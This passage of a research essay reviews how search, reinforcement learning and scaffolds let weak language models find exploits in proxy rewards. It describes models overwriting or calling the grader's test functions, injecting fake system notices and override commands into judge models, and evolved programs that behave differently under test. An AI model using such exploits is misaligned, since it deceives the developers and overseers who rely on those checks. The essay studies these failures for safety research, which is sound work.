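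The form of the search also affects how much a strong model helps. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved 10 to 20 lines of code with small language models, used millions of samples, and did not benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve rewrites entire files, needs only thousands of samples, and benefits from larger models. It also uses richer prompts and more compute for evaluation, so we can't attribute the drop in samples to stronger models alone. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used weaker ones, perhaps because the weaker models' proposals added variety.

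### When search exploits its own feedback

Search that relies on a flawed guide can do worse than search without one. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 samples, and it often fell behind. On the easier questions, extra compute made beam search less accurate but did not have this effect on best-of-n. Some of beam search's solutions ended in repetitive steps that added no information, and others were only one or two steps long. A variant that looked several steps ahead before scoring each candidate generally did worst for the compute it used, partly because looking ahead itself took compute. On moderately hard questions, beam search stayed ahead of best-of-n, and on the hardest, no method made much progress.

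*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) attributes the decline to repeated selection. Choosing the top score favours overrated candidates, as in best-of-n, but guided search makes this choice at every step. If each step carries a 5% risk that an overrated dead end displaces the last good candidate, the risk of losing that candidate is 46% over 12 steps and 87% over 40, the maximum number of rounds in Snell and colleagues' experiments. A wider beam reduces the risk, because several dead ends must be overrated at once, but doesn't eliminate it.

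This makes guided search a harsher test of a proxy than best-of-n with the same model and budget. However, some of the exploits it finds may be specific to that model. Snell and colleagues first tried a process reward model trained on human ratings of GPT-4's steps. Even best-of-n with PaLM 2 exploited it easily, which they think was probably because PaLM 2's outputs differ from GPT-4's. Exploits from such a mismatch may not carry over to a stronger model.

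### Exploits found without understanding

Search can find exploits without any understanding of the task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 accounts of evolutionary algorithms that surprised the people running them. In some cases, evolution found and used unknown software or hardware bugs. In others, it maximized the stated measure in a way that defeated the measure's purpose.

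*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells one of these accounts, an experiment by Wilke and colleagues with self-copying computer programs. To block every mutation that made a program copy itself faster, the researchers ran each mutant in an isolated test environment and discarded it if it outpaced its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognize the test inputs and stop copying themselves during the test.

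Random mutation and selection were enough to produce behavior that, in a language model, we would call deceiving the overseer. A program that happened to be slow on the test inputs passed the filter, and any gain in speed outside the test left it with more descendants. A weak model's lack of understanding therefore doesn't rule out exploits that look adversarial, if evaluations take little compute and small improvements are rewarded. Anecdotes can't establish how often this happens, because researchers seldom write up the runs in which nothing strange occurred.

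Better intermediate feedback can also uncover an exploit that earlier methods missed. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained to find a character called the Oracle in the deeper levels of NetHack, a dungeon game. Its training included an extra reward based on a language model's assessment of progress in the game. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than earlier agents, but it never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations, and waited until a nearby monster took on the Oracle's appearance. The environment's success check counted this as finding the Oracle. The agent was trained with reinforcement learning rather than tree search, but the researchers' tentative explanation is relevant to both. They think the extra reward led the agent to explore more deeply and so encounter rarer parts of the game,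 which would mean the reward did not have to point at the exploit.

### Language models that write the mutations

When a language model proposes the changes, fewer are useless, and the search can use what the model knows about software and other models. Terence Tao, who worked on the AlphaEvolve experiments with Georgiev, writes in *math discovery at scale* that the system was extremely good at finding exploits in the code that checked its answers. One task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place. Georgiev and colleagues prevented this with a score that penalizes very short sides.

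They also record in unusual detail how an exploit developed as the score rose. In a logic puzzle, a program could put two yes/no questions to three guards and then open one of three doors, which hid $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and one followed a more complicated rule. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a question that in theory guarantees the $110, but it earned only $83 on average because its convoluted wording confused the guards.

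| What the evolved question did | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Asked the logically perfect question | $83 |
| Asked it in clearer words | $93 to $94 |
| Presented it as an objective fact-check | $96 |
| Told the guard to answer as the truthful guard would | $98 |
| Claimed a system error that required a truthful answer | $103 |
| Announced an override of the guard's instructions | $110 |

Each approach scored higher than the one before it, so selection by score would have favoured a gradual drift from clear wording to manipulation. But AlphaEvolve's notes also include an explicit proposal to try *prompt injection*, writing text that overrides another model's instructions. The experiment doesn't show how much the rising score contributed and how much the idea did. A weaker model might have reached the same exploit after many more rounds, or might never have got past rewording the question.

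Other exploits can't be reached through gradual improvement. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, wrote programs for a cloud scheduling task. Some of them searched the chain of running functions for the evaluator's own, used those to test several solutions, and returned the best. These programs typically scored above 0.015, while genuine ones peaked at about 0.01. A program that locates the evaluator but can't use it gains nothing, so the model presumably used ordinary knowledge of Python to write most of the exploit at once, whereas blind mutation would have had to assemble all of it by luck.

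An exploit also has more influence in evolutionary search than in best-of-n, because it can become a parent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and spread through the population. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) uses a typical evolutionary loop as a baseline, in which a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. If 19 legitimate candidates each score 1 and one exploit scores 10, the exploit has a 34% chance of being picked at each draw, and a child with two independently drawn parents has a 57% chance of descending from it.

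This is inconvenient for a researcher who wants to collect many different exploits, since the search mostly refines the first one it finds. The loop in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* addresses this by scoring each strategy against an environment with a changing set of patched loopholes. Another option is to reward variety, but then the measure of variety becomes a proxy too. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system that generated programming puzzles and tried to fill an archive with every combination of ten skills. A second language model labelled the skills that each puzzle required. In a run starting from only three puzzles, the generator began to add comments claiming that a puzzle required a skill such as string manipulation, and the labelling model copied the claim. The archive filled up with simple scripts. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling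 model only the code.

### Which exploits guided search can reach

Guided search is most useful when partial progress raises the score. Georgiev and colleagues found this with honest solutions. One of their problems asks for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another. A count of touching pairs would not reflect near misses, so they scored the distances between the cylinders, which made the search faster and more successful. The exploits in the invoice example from the first section also differ in whether partial progress raises the score. A weak model can build up the stored-answer exploit one answer at a time, because each answer passes one more visible test, whereas altering the test runner has no effect on the score until it works.

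The evaluator must also be fast, because the search uses it repeatedly. Jones could play about 1,000 matches per second on one graphics processor. A single evaluation in the logic puzzle took 72 calls to a language model, so Georgiev and colleagues used very cheap models as guards, and those models turned out to be the weak point. A cheap model was also the weak point in a game where programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. The model was given the function and told never to reveal it, but it sometimes repeated the formula in its answer, and the best programs became those that tricked it into doing so most quickly. Replacing an expensive evaluator with a cheap one can therefore create exploits that a stronger model would not encounter with the original evaluator.

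Finally, search can find an exploit only if the search space contains it. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), AlphaEvolve could change only a function that turned a fixed list of numbers into a ranking, while the simulation and the scoring code stayed the same. Weak tests or a scoring defect could still produce a perfect score, but the function was not supposed to touch anything outside itself. In the cloud scheduling task, by contrast, the programs could look up the evaluator's functions and call them. A researcher who confines a weak model to a small search space to save computation may therefore exclude the exploits that a stronger agent with ordinary access to the machine would use.

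## Many steps of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning updates the model's parameters, so an exploit that the model uses once in a thousand attempts can become its usual answer after a few hundred training steps. Each update also changes what the model is likely to try next. Best-of-n sampling and guided search leave the parameters unchanged, so the model starts every new task with the same propensities.

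### How a rare behaviour becomes common

A widely used training method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. At each step the model writes a group of answers to each of several prompts, and the proxy scores them. GRPO then compares every answer with the rest of its group by calculating its *advantage*,

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the answer's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, and larger advantages have larger effects. The updated model then writes the next batch.

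When the proxy only accepts or rejects, the advantage depends on how many answers in the group it accepts. For groups of eight:

| Answers accepted | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

Training reinforces an exploit most strongly on prompts where nearly all other answers fail. If all eight answers to a prompt get the same reward, they give plain GRPO no training signal.

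If each step uses 256 answers and the model produces some exploit once in 1,000 attempts, the exploit appears about once every four steps. Each reward makes it slightly more common, so the next one tends to come sooner, and growth speeds up once several answers per step contain it. If the model instead produced the exploit once in a trillion attempts, the first appearance would take about four billion steps on average, and GRPO would have nothing to reinforce until then. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, cites a formal version of this limit by Davis and Recht, in which no algorithm in this family can make progress if the starting model cannot generate any correct answer.

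However, a behaviour can become more likely without ever appearing in training, because all of a model's behaviours share the same parameters. Suppose an exploit requires six habits, each of which the model shows 1% of the time, independently of the others. The full combination has a propensity of one in a trillion. If other tasks reward each habit separately until the model shows it 80% of the time, the propensity of the combination rises to 26%, even if the model never produced all six together during training. Best-of-n can't do this, because it makes an output at most n times as likely. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new reasoning abilities this way, by improving the model's performance on simple sub-tasks it can already solve and then chaining them.

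### Which loophole a model finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether developers can predict a model's first exploit before training starts. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. As the proxy, they used an AI judge, a second language model that compared each answer with the reference answer. They approximated the true objective with a rule-based checker hidden from the trained model.

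AI judges sometimes accept absurd answers. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", a bare claim that the answer is correct, and a fake system notice instructing the grader to say yes. They measured each judge's false positive rate on a string by submitting it as the answer to 471 problems. Of the seven judges, one accepted no string on more than 0.4% of problems, while a much larger one accepted "{" on 84.7% but almost never accepted the others.

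The model hardly ever wrote these junk answers by itself, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it to raise its propensity for each pattern. They took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers and replaced some with junk, so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the model, so that every pattern appeared once at each percentage and propensity varied independently of what the judges accepted. Before reinforcement learning, they sampled each version to measure its propensities and recorded every pattern's exposure per training step, which is propensity times false positive rate times the 256 answers in a step.

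The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, two difficulty levels and the three seeded versions. Nine used three judges not used in the earlier analysis, and three used a model without junk in its fine-tuning data. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test outputs that followed it and passed the judge despite being wrong rose by at least five percentage points in two successive checks.

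The model exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of false positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only six runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs it had neither. A developer who audited only the judge would therefore have identified the wrong pattern in half of these 12 runs.

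These 12 runs are not fully independent, because they start from only three fine-tuned models. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more, each from its own starting model. They seeded only two patterns in each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure's prediction was correct in all six runs. The table shows one run for each pair.

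| Pattern | Propensity | False positive rate | Exposure per step | Step of onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| Unfinished "proof" that the answer is correct | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | none |
| | | | | |
| "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| | | | | |
| Unfinished "proof" that the answer is correct | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
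| Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | none |

A judge's accuracy on the model's answers was a poor guide to how easily it could be exploited. One fine-tuned judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on those answers, compared with 93.3% for the original judge it was fine-tuned from. But the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard prompts, the trained model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three.

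Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight tries. On easy prompts, solved five to seven times in eight, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 stayed flat. The advantage formula explains at least part of this difference. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard prompts and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on a hard prompt. The hard and easy sets also had different mixes of problem sources, which leaves some doubt about how much of the gap is due to difficulty.

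Exposure doesn't account for competition within a group, which caused one prediction to fail. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one pattern and predicted which other pattern would take over. They were right in three. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the starting model's answers overall. The predicted pattern therefore had almost no advantage, and a different one took over.

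Exposure also predicts only which exploit the model adopts first. In four of the six two-pattern runs, the first exploit had a lower false positive rate than the other, and in three of those four, the other had replaced it by step 300. Once most answers in a group use the first exploit, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so only a pattern the judge accepts more often can still become more common. In the fourth run, the model had already stopped producing the other exploit, so the first one stayed. This is modestly encouraging for the use of weak models, because two models with different propensities may start with different exploits and still converge on the one the proxy accepts most, provided that neither stops sampling it too early.

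### What thousands of extra steps might buy

Across the 12 runs with exploitation, the number of steps before the model began exploiting a pattern was roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's exposure. Lyu and colleagues suggest that exploitation requires a roughly fixed number of rewarded responses to begin. In their main runs, the exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 by then.

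We can use these figures to estimate how long the unseeded model would need. It produced the 14 junk patterns in 19 of 174,760 responses, or about once in 9,200. With 256 responses per step, it would produce fewer than 0.03 rewarded responses per step, even if the judge accepted every junk pattern. Collecting 234 rewarded responses would take about 8,400 steps, and collecting 804 would take about 29,000. A curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their onset times gives about 11,000 steps when extended to the same exposure. The model would therefore need very roughly 28 to 96 times the 300 steps they ran. At the speed of their runs without a takeover, this would take one graphics processor one to four weeks.

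This is an extrapolation to an exposure about 70 times lower than that of any run's first exploit, and several things could make the true number much larger:

- The 19 responses cover all 14 patterns together. Any single pattern is rarer, and most judges reject many of them.
- The hard set has 2,229 training problems and each step uses 32, so the model would see every problem more than 100 times. It would probably learn to solve many of them honestly, which would raise the group average and shrink the exploit's advantage.
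- At this exposure the model would get one reward every 36 steps at best, and other updates could undo its effect in between. Seeded patterns faded in the experiment unless the judge accepted them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds that prompts a model solves only through repeated sampling are fragile under this kind of training.

The number could also be much smaller. The estimate assumes that rewards keep arriving at the starting rate, but each reward can make the next more likely. In the two-pattern runs, the winning patterns were rewarded at 2.1 to 3.4 times their starting exposure, and onset came at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step. This compounding could matter far more over thousands of steps. None of the three unseeded control runs showed exploitation, but they can't settle the question because each would have received at most about eight rewards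 at the starting rate.

### A small model that overwrote its own tests

A different experiment suggests that the estimate could be too high by a factor of ten or more. Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, wrote solutions to medium and hard programming problems, which the grader checked by calling a function named `run_tests()`. If the model's code defined a function with that name, the new function replaced the grader's. The prompt mentioned the name but not the loophole. Before training, and without seeding, the model used or attempted this exploit in 0.09% of its responses.

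The model discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, with 256 responses per step. By the end of training, at step 200, it gave a wrong solution and passed using its own test function about 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the tests. A model trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports another training experiment in which the same kind of exploit reached 49.8% of responses.

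A propensity of 0.09% gives an exposure of at most 0.23 per step. At that exposure, Lyu and colleagues' curve would put onset at about 1,300 steps. At the starting rate, the model would have written only about 20 such responses by step 90. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because they used different models, learning rates, tasks and definitions of onset. But researchers clearly can't assume that an exploit needs the same number of rewards in every training setup.

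The same experiment shows a behaviour growing without direct reward. In one variant, a perfect detector removed every successful hack from the training data. The hacking rate still rose to 0.9%, because the model was still rewarded for correct solutions that also redefined the test function. This is a small example of the route described earlier, in which rewarding one behaviour makes a related one more likely.

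### A trace of examples from a stronger model

Long training does not always lead a model to an available exploit. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files. The first held the numbers, the target and a blank for the solution, and the second held the test. A model could solve the puzzle, or it could cheat by changing the numbers or target or by rewriting the test so that it always passed. Only two of the eight models trained directly with GRPO learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

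Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of those were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being asked to. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated, but within 100 steps of reinforcement learning several had begun to exploit the test, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96% of puzzles. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats before fine-tuning the same model, cheating stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning.

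The hacking rate depended on both the amount of cheating in the fine-tuning data and the model. Llama 3.1 8B's rate stayed near zero even after fine-tuning on the examples. Llama 3.2 3B hacked less than 20% of the time after the original fine-tuning, but about 80% of the time when cheats made up at least 5% of a smaller set of 2,000 examples. Khalifa and colleagues attribute such differences to a mix of capacity, architecture and earlier training data.

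The examples may also determine which exploit a model adopts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach. Because the models differ, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the examples. Still, it suggests that a few hundred lines of examples from a stronger model can make a particular exploit frequent enough for GRPO to amplify, which additional steps might not do. Someone must already have the exploit to use this method, so it is better suited to studying known exploits than to discovering new ones.

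### Does training sharpen a model or extend it?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. Most of the evidence concerns correct answers on mathematics and coding problems. The usual test compares a model's coverage before and after training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything the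 trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more likely to produce solutions that the base models already sampled. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the share of problems solved at any number of attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the distribution of models' outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

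The main evidence on the other side is ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and others. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Liu and others found that prolonged reinforcement learning expanded what a model could solve in domains where the starting model did poorly.

Two replies from 2026 argue that falling coverage can hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. Further training on that problem can't add to coverage, but it still concentrates the model on a few familiar solutions. They found that some problems a seven-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable early in training, while a larger number of previously solvable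 problems became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, coverage at 256 attempts rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks.

This result has two weaknesses as evidence that training lets a model solve problems that repeated sampling could not. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the "unsolvable" problems may have been ones the model could already solve, but rarely. The method also relies on penalizing wrong answers when the whole group is wrong, whereas plain GRPO makes no update in that case. These penalties can make a model's habitual mistakes less likely, but they don't favor any particular alternative.

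Nguyen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on easy problems, hard problems, or both. Training on hard problems alone raised its coverage at 128 attempts by 1.1 points on one benchmark and 0.2 on another, but lowered it by 0.9 on a third. Training on both lowered coverage on all three. When they extended the training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, overall coverage fell because the model forgot easy problems, but it kept solving more of the problems on which it had originally scored zero. They think the findings conflict because forgetting outweighs the gains on mathematics, where the starting model is already good, while there is little to forget on unfamiliar tasks.

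Training on hard problems can probably teach a model some solutions that the starting model would produce only after a very large number of samples. The measured gains are small, though, and none of these experiments shows a weak model acquiring the general abilities of a much stronger one.

### What this means for finding exploits with a weak model

If training only sharpens what a model already does, many steps of reinforcement learning on a weak model are mainly an efficient way to sample from it. They make a rare exploit common enough that developers can't overlook it, and they show how far true performance falls once the exploit spreads. A run that ends without exploitation would indicate only that the weak model was unlikely to find an exploit. The exploits described above fit this reading. Lyu and colleagues seeded theirs, Khalifa and colleagues' largest effects followed cheating examples,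 and Qwen3-4B already overwrote its tests about once in 1,100 responses.

As in evolutionary search, one exploit displaces the others, so a single run is a poor way to collect many. Lyu and colleagues' runs each produced at most two. To find more, a researcher could block each exploit and train again, or draw many samples from the model before training and check which failures the proxy accepts.

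If training can extend what a model can do, a weak model might eventually reach exploits that it practically never samples at first. Like guided search, this requires rewards for intermediate steps, but those rewards can come from entirely different tasks. In the invoice example, the weak model altered the test runner once in a trillion attempts. Training on ordinary software work might reward it for inspecting how tests run, editing configuration files and repairing a broken test runner. It would then be much more likely to combine these skills into the exploit, which would make it a better stand-in for a stronger model than if it had trained longer on invoices alone.

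More steps on the invoice task itself would probably not help. GRPO would amplify the stored answers first, because they score as well as the other exploit and are far more common at the start. Once every program in a group passes every test, all the advantages are zero, so training stops favouring anything new. Further training could push the model towards the other exploit only after the developer changed the tests so that stored answers fail.

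## Scaffolds, tools and larger inference budgets

A developer can also change the scaffold, the software around a model, without changing the model's parameters. A good scaffold often lets a weak model solve problems that it fails when asked directly. Part of the improvement comes from extra computation and part from extra information. The difference matters when a weak model is used as a stand-in for a stronger one, because if the scaffold already contains the key idea, the weak model's success doesn't show that it would have had the idea itself.

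### What the software around a model does

Most scaffolds run a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next action. Tools return facts the model would otherwise have to guess, such as whether a program compiles. Memory lets the work continue after the transcript exceeds the model's input limit, often by replacing older turns with a summary. Retries let the model submit another answer, with or without feedback on the last one.

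A scaffold can also divide a task into pieces, which helps most when small errors accumulate. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, for example, it completes the whole task with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the scaffold checks every step and allows one retry, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time. This only works if the check catches the errors. Retrying also does almost nothing for a step that the model gets right once in a million attempts.

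### Added compute and added information

Added compute means spending more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on the same information, as in drawing eight patches from GPT-5.4 nano instead of one. Added information is anything the model could not have worked out from its original input. It may come from the environment, such as an error message printed by a program, or from the designer, such as a prompt that names the file containing a flaw. Information from the environment is usually fair in a comparison because a stronger model on the same task could have run the program too. Information from the designer is fair only if the designer could have supplied it without knowing the answer.

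*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one kind of feedback helps agents. The agents were given the source code of real programs and had 24 hours to find an input that would make the program take a particular branch. The test was run with and without a checker that the agents could use to see roughly how close an input had come. Across seven models in the same scaffold, the average success rate was 19.3% without the checker and 36.4% with it.

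Three of the model families appear in two versions, which allows a comparison that Shi and colleagues don't emphasize.

| Family | Earlier model, no checker | Later model, no checker | Earlier model, with checker | Later model, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi (K2.6 and K3) | 8.3% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| GLM (5.1 and 5.2) | 1.7% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen (3.7-Max and 3.8-Max) | 15.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |

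The checker narrowed the gap between the weaker and stronger models in all three families and closed it in one. Each figure comes from one attempt at each of 60 tasks, so a difference of a few points could be chance. Still, the pattern fits the twelve-step exploit in the section on tree search, where feedback on partial progress also narrowed the gap.

The choice of scaffold mattered about as much. With the checker available, Qwen3.7-Max succeeded on 30.0% of tasks in the Claude Code scaffold, 13.3% in Qwen Coder and none in a generic scaffold called Terminus 2. A weak model's failure in one scaffold is therefore poor evidence that it can't do the task.

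### Do older models catch up when they get more tokens?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the best data on added compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations each of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six models used the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model had five runs at every task under each of two feedback conditions. In one, the model received feedback on whether its answer was correct (or a partial score on the medical benchmark), and in the other it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

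A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if three answers in a row were equivalent. On the four pass/fail benchmarks, a run counted as a success if any answer was correct. The first gain in the table is the improvement from the usual token budget to the larger one, and the second is the improvement from the first submission to the best result after resubmitting. The two gains overlap, so they can't be added.

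| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Gain from larger budget, points | Gain from resubmitting, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
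| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

These figures are averages over models that differ widely. For the gain on FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues report a spread of 11.0 points, nearly as large as the gain itself. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets were already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), which summarises the same programme of work, starts from one million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks by ten million.

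Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro the figures were 16.0 and 12.7, and on the other three benchmarks McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback had no significant effect on eventual success. A good part of the gain from extra attempts on the exam therefore came from the grader's information. A search for proxy exploits can usually use the proxy's scores as feedback legitimately, because any model optimized against the proxy would receive them anyway.

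The older models mostly did not catch up when all models had the same large budget. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed individual tasks on the five benchmarks and on a set of 71 short cybersecurity challenges. On all six, newer models solved more of the tasks in at least two separate runs. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while later ones generally kept improving. That result is based on 12 problems, and the pattern was weaker without feedback. In a simulated attack on a company network with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, the oldest of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped making progress, apparently because it had reached the limit of its abilities.

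On the 71 security challenges, however, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, including older ones such as OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), an earlier study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget raised success on such tasks by about the same amount, but that older models gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

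An older model with a large budget can beat a newer one with a small budget. AISI measures a model's time horizon on security tasks as the time a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. It estimates that one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million, while that of the best models at the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The weaker model's large-budget result exceeded the best models' small-budget result, but the gap between them was wider when both had 50 million tokens than when both had 2.5 million.

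How the tokens are spent also affects the gap between older and newer models. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten short runs instead of one long one, the average success rate rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from this than older ones, and some of the newest did worse. Many separate attempts may therefore close more of the gap than one long attempt, since newer models seem better at using a long run. All these results come from one deliberately simple scaffold, and older models might perform better with a better one.

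### Ten inexpensive models and 95 real flaws

Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, tested how well cheap models can do on security flaws in real software with the help of a scaffold. The researchers all work for or have ties to AISLE, a company that sells AI-based vulnerability detection. They chose 95 publicly disclosed flaws in eight open-source projects, whose discovery AISLE credits to its own AI system. They ran ten models in one fixed scaffold. Five were small proprietary models, and five had publicly available weights and 3 to 13 billion *active* parameters (those used for any one token).

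The scaffold had the model examine the code in four separate passes. In half of the runs, the model first wrote a briefing on what the code did and where outside data entered. Three rounds of review and a final ruling then filtered the reported flaws. A larger model graded the reports without being told their source. It gave credit only if a report identified the same code, cause, attack condition and consequence as the public record.

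The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, recovered 65 of the 95 flaws (68%), and the weakest, Mistral Small 4, recovered 38 (40%). For every model, four passes found about 12 to 20 more flaws than one. One pass from each of the four leading models found 68 flaws on average, slightly more than four passes from the best model alone. The briefing is mostly added compute, because the model writes it itself, and it made little difference. Across all 950 pairings of a model and a flaw, the models recovered the flaw in 514 with the briefing and 493 without it.

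*HoF-Bench* reports no false-alarm rate, because every task contains a known flaw and nobody checked whether the other reported flaws were real. The closest figure is the number of distinct findings a person would have to review for each known flaw recovered, which averaged 3.4 without the briefing and 4.1 with it. Some of the other findings may be real flaws, but most files in a large project contain no serious flaw, so a scan of the whole project would probably produce many more findings for each real one.

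The scaffold also narrowed the search by supplying between one and seven files for each task, including the one with the flaw. These files had a median total of 911 lines. With the briefing, the median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but 31% of those in C, and nine of the eleven flaws that every model missed were in C. Simecek and colleagues speculate that in C the evidence often lies outside the supplied files. If so, the models did well where the supplied files contained the evidence they needed.

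In this study, no leading model searched for flaws, so we can't tell from the 68% how much of the gap between cheap and expensive models the scaffold closed. The sample also favours success because it includes only flaws that an AI system had already found. And since the flaws are public, some models' training data may have included descriptions of them.

### How much of the discovery the isolation had done

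*HoF-Bench* grew out of a smaller and more controversial test. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and restricted access to the model. That month AISLE published Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, which tested eight small or inexpensive models on the code containing two of these flaws. All eight found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one with 3.6 billion active parameters. Only one model, with 5.1 billion active parameters, recovered the full analysis of a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, though another came close.

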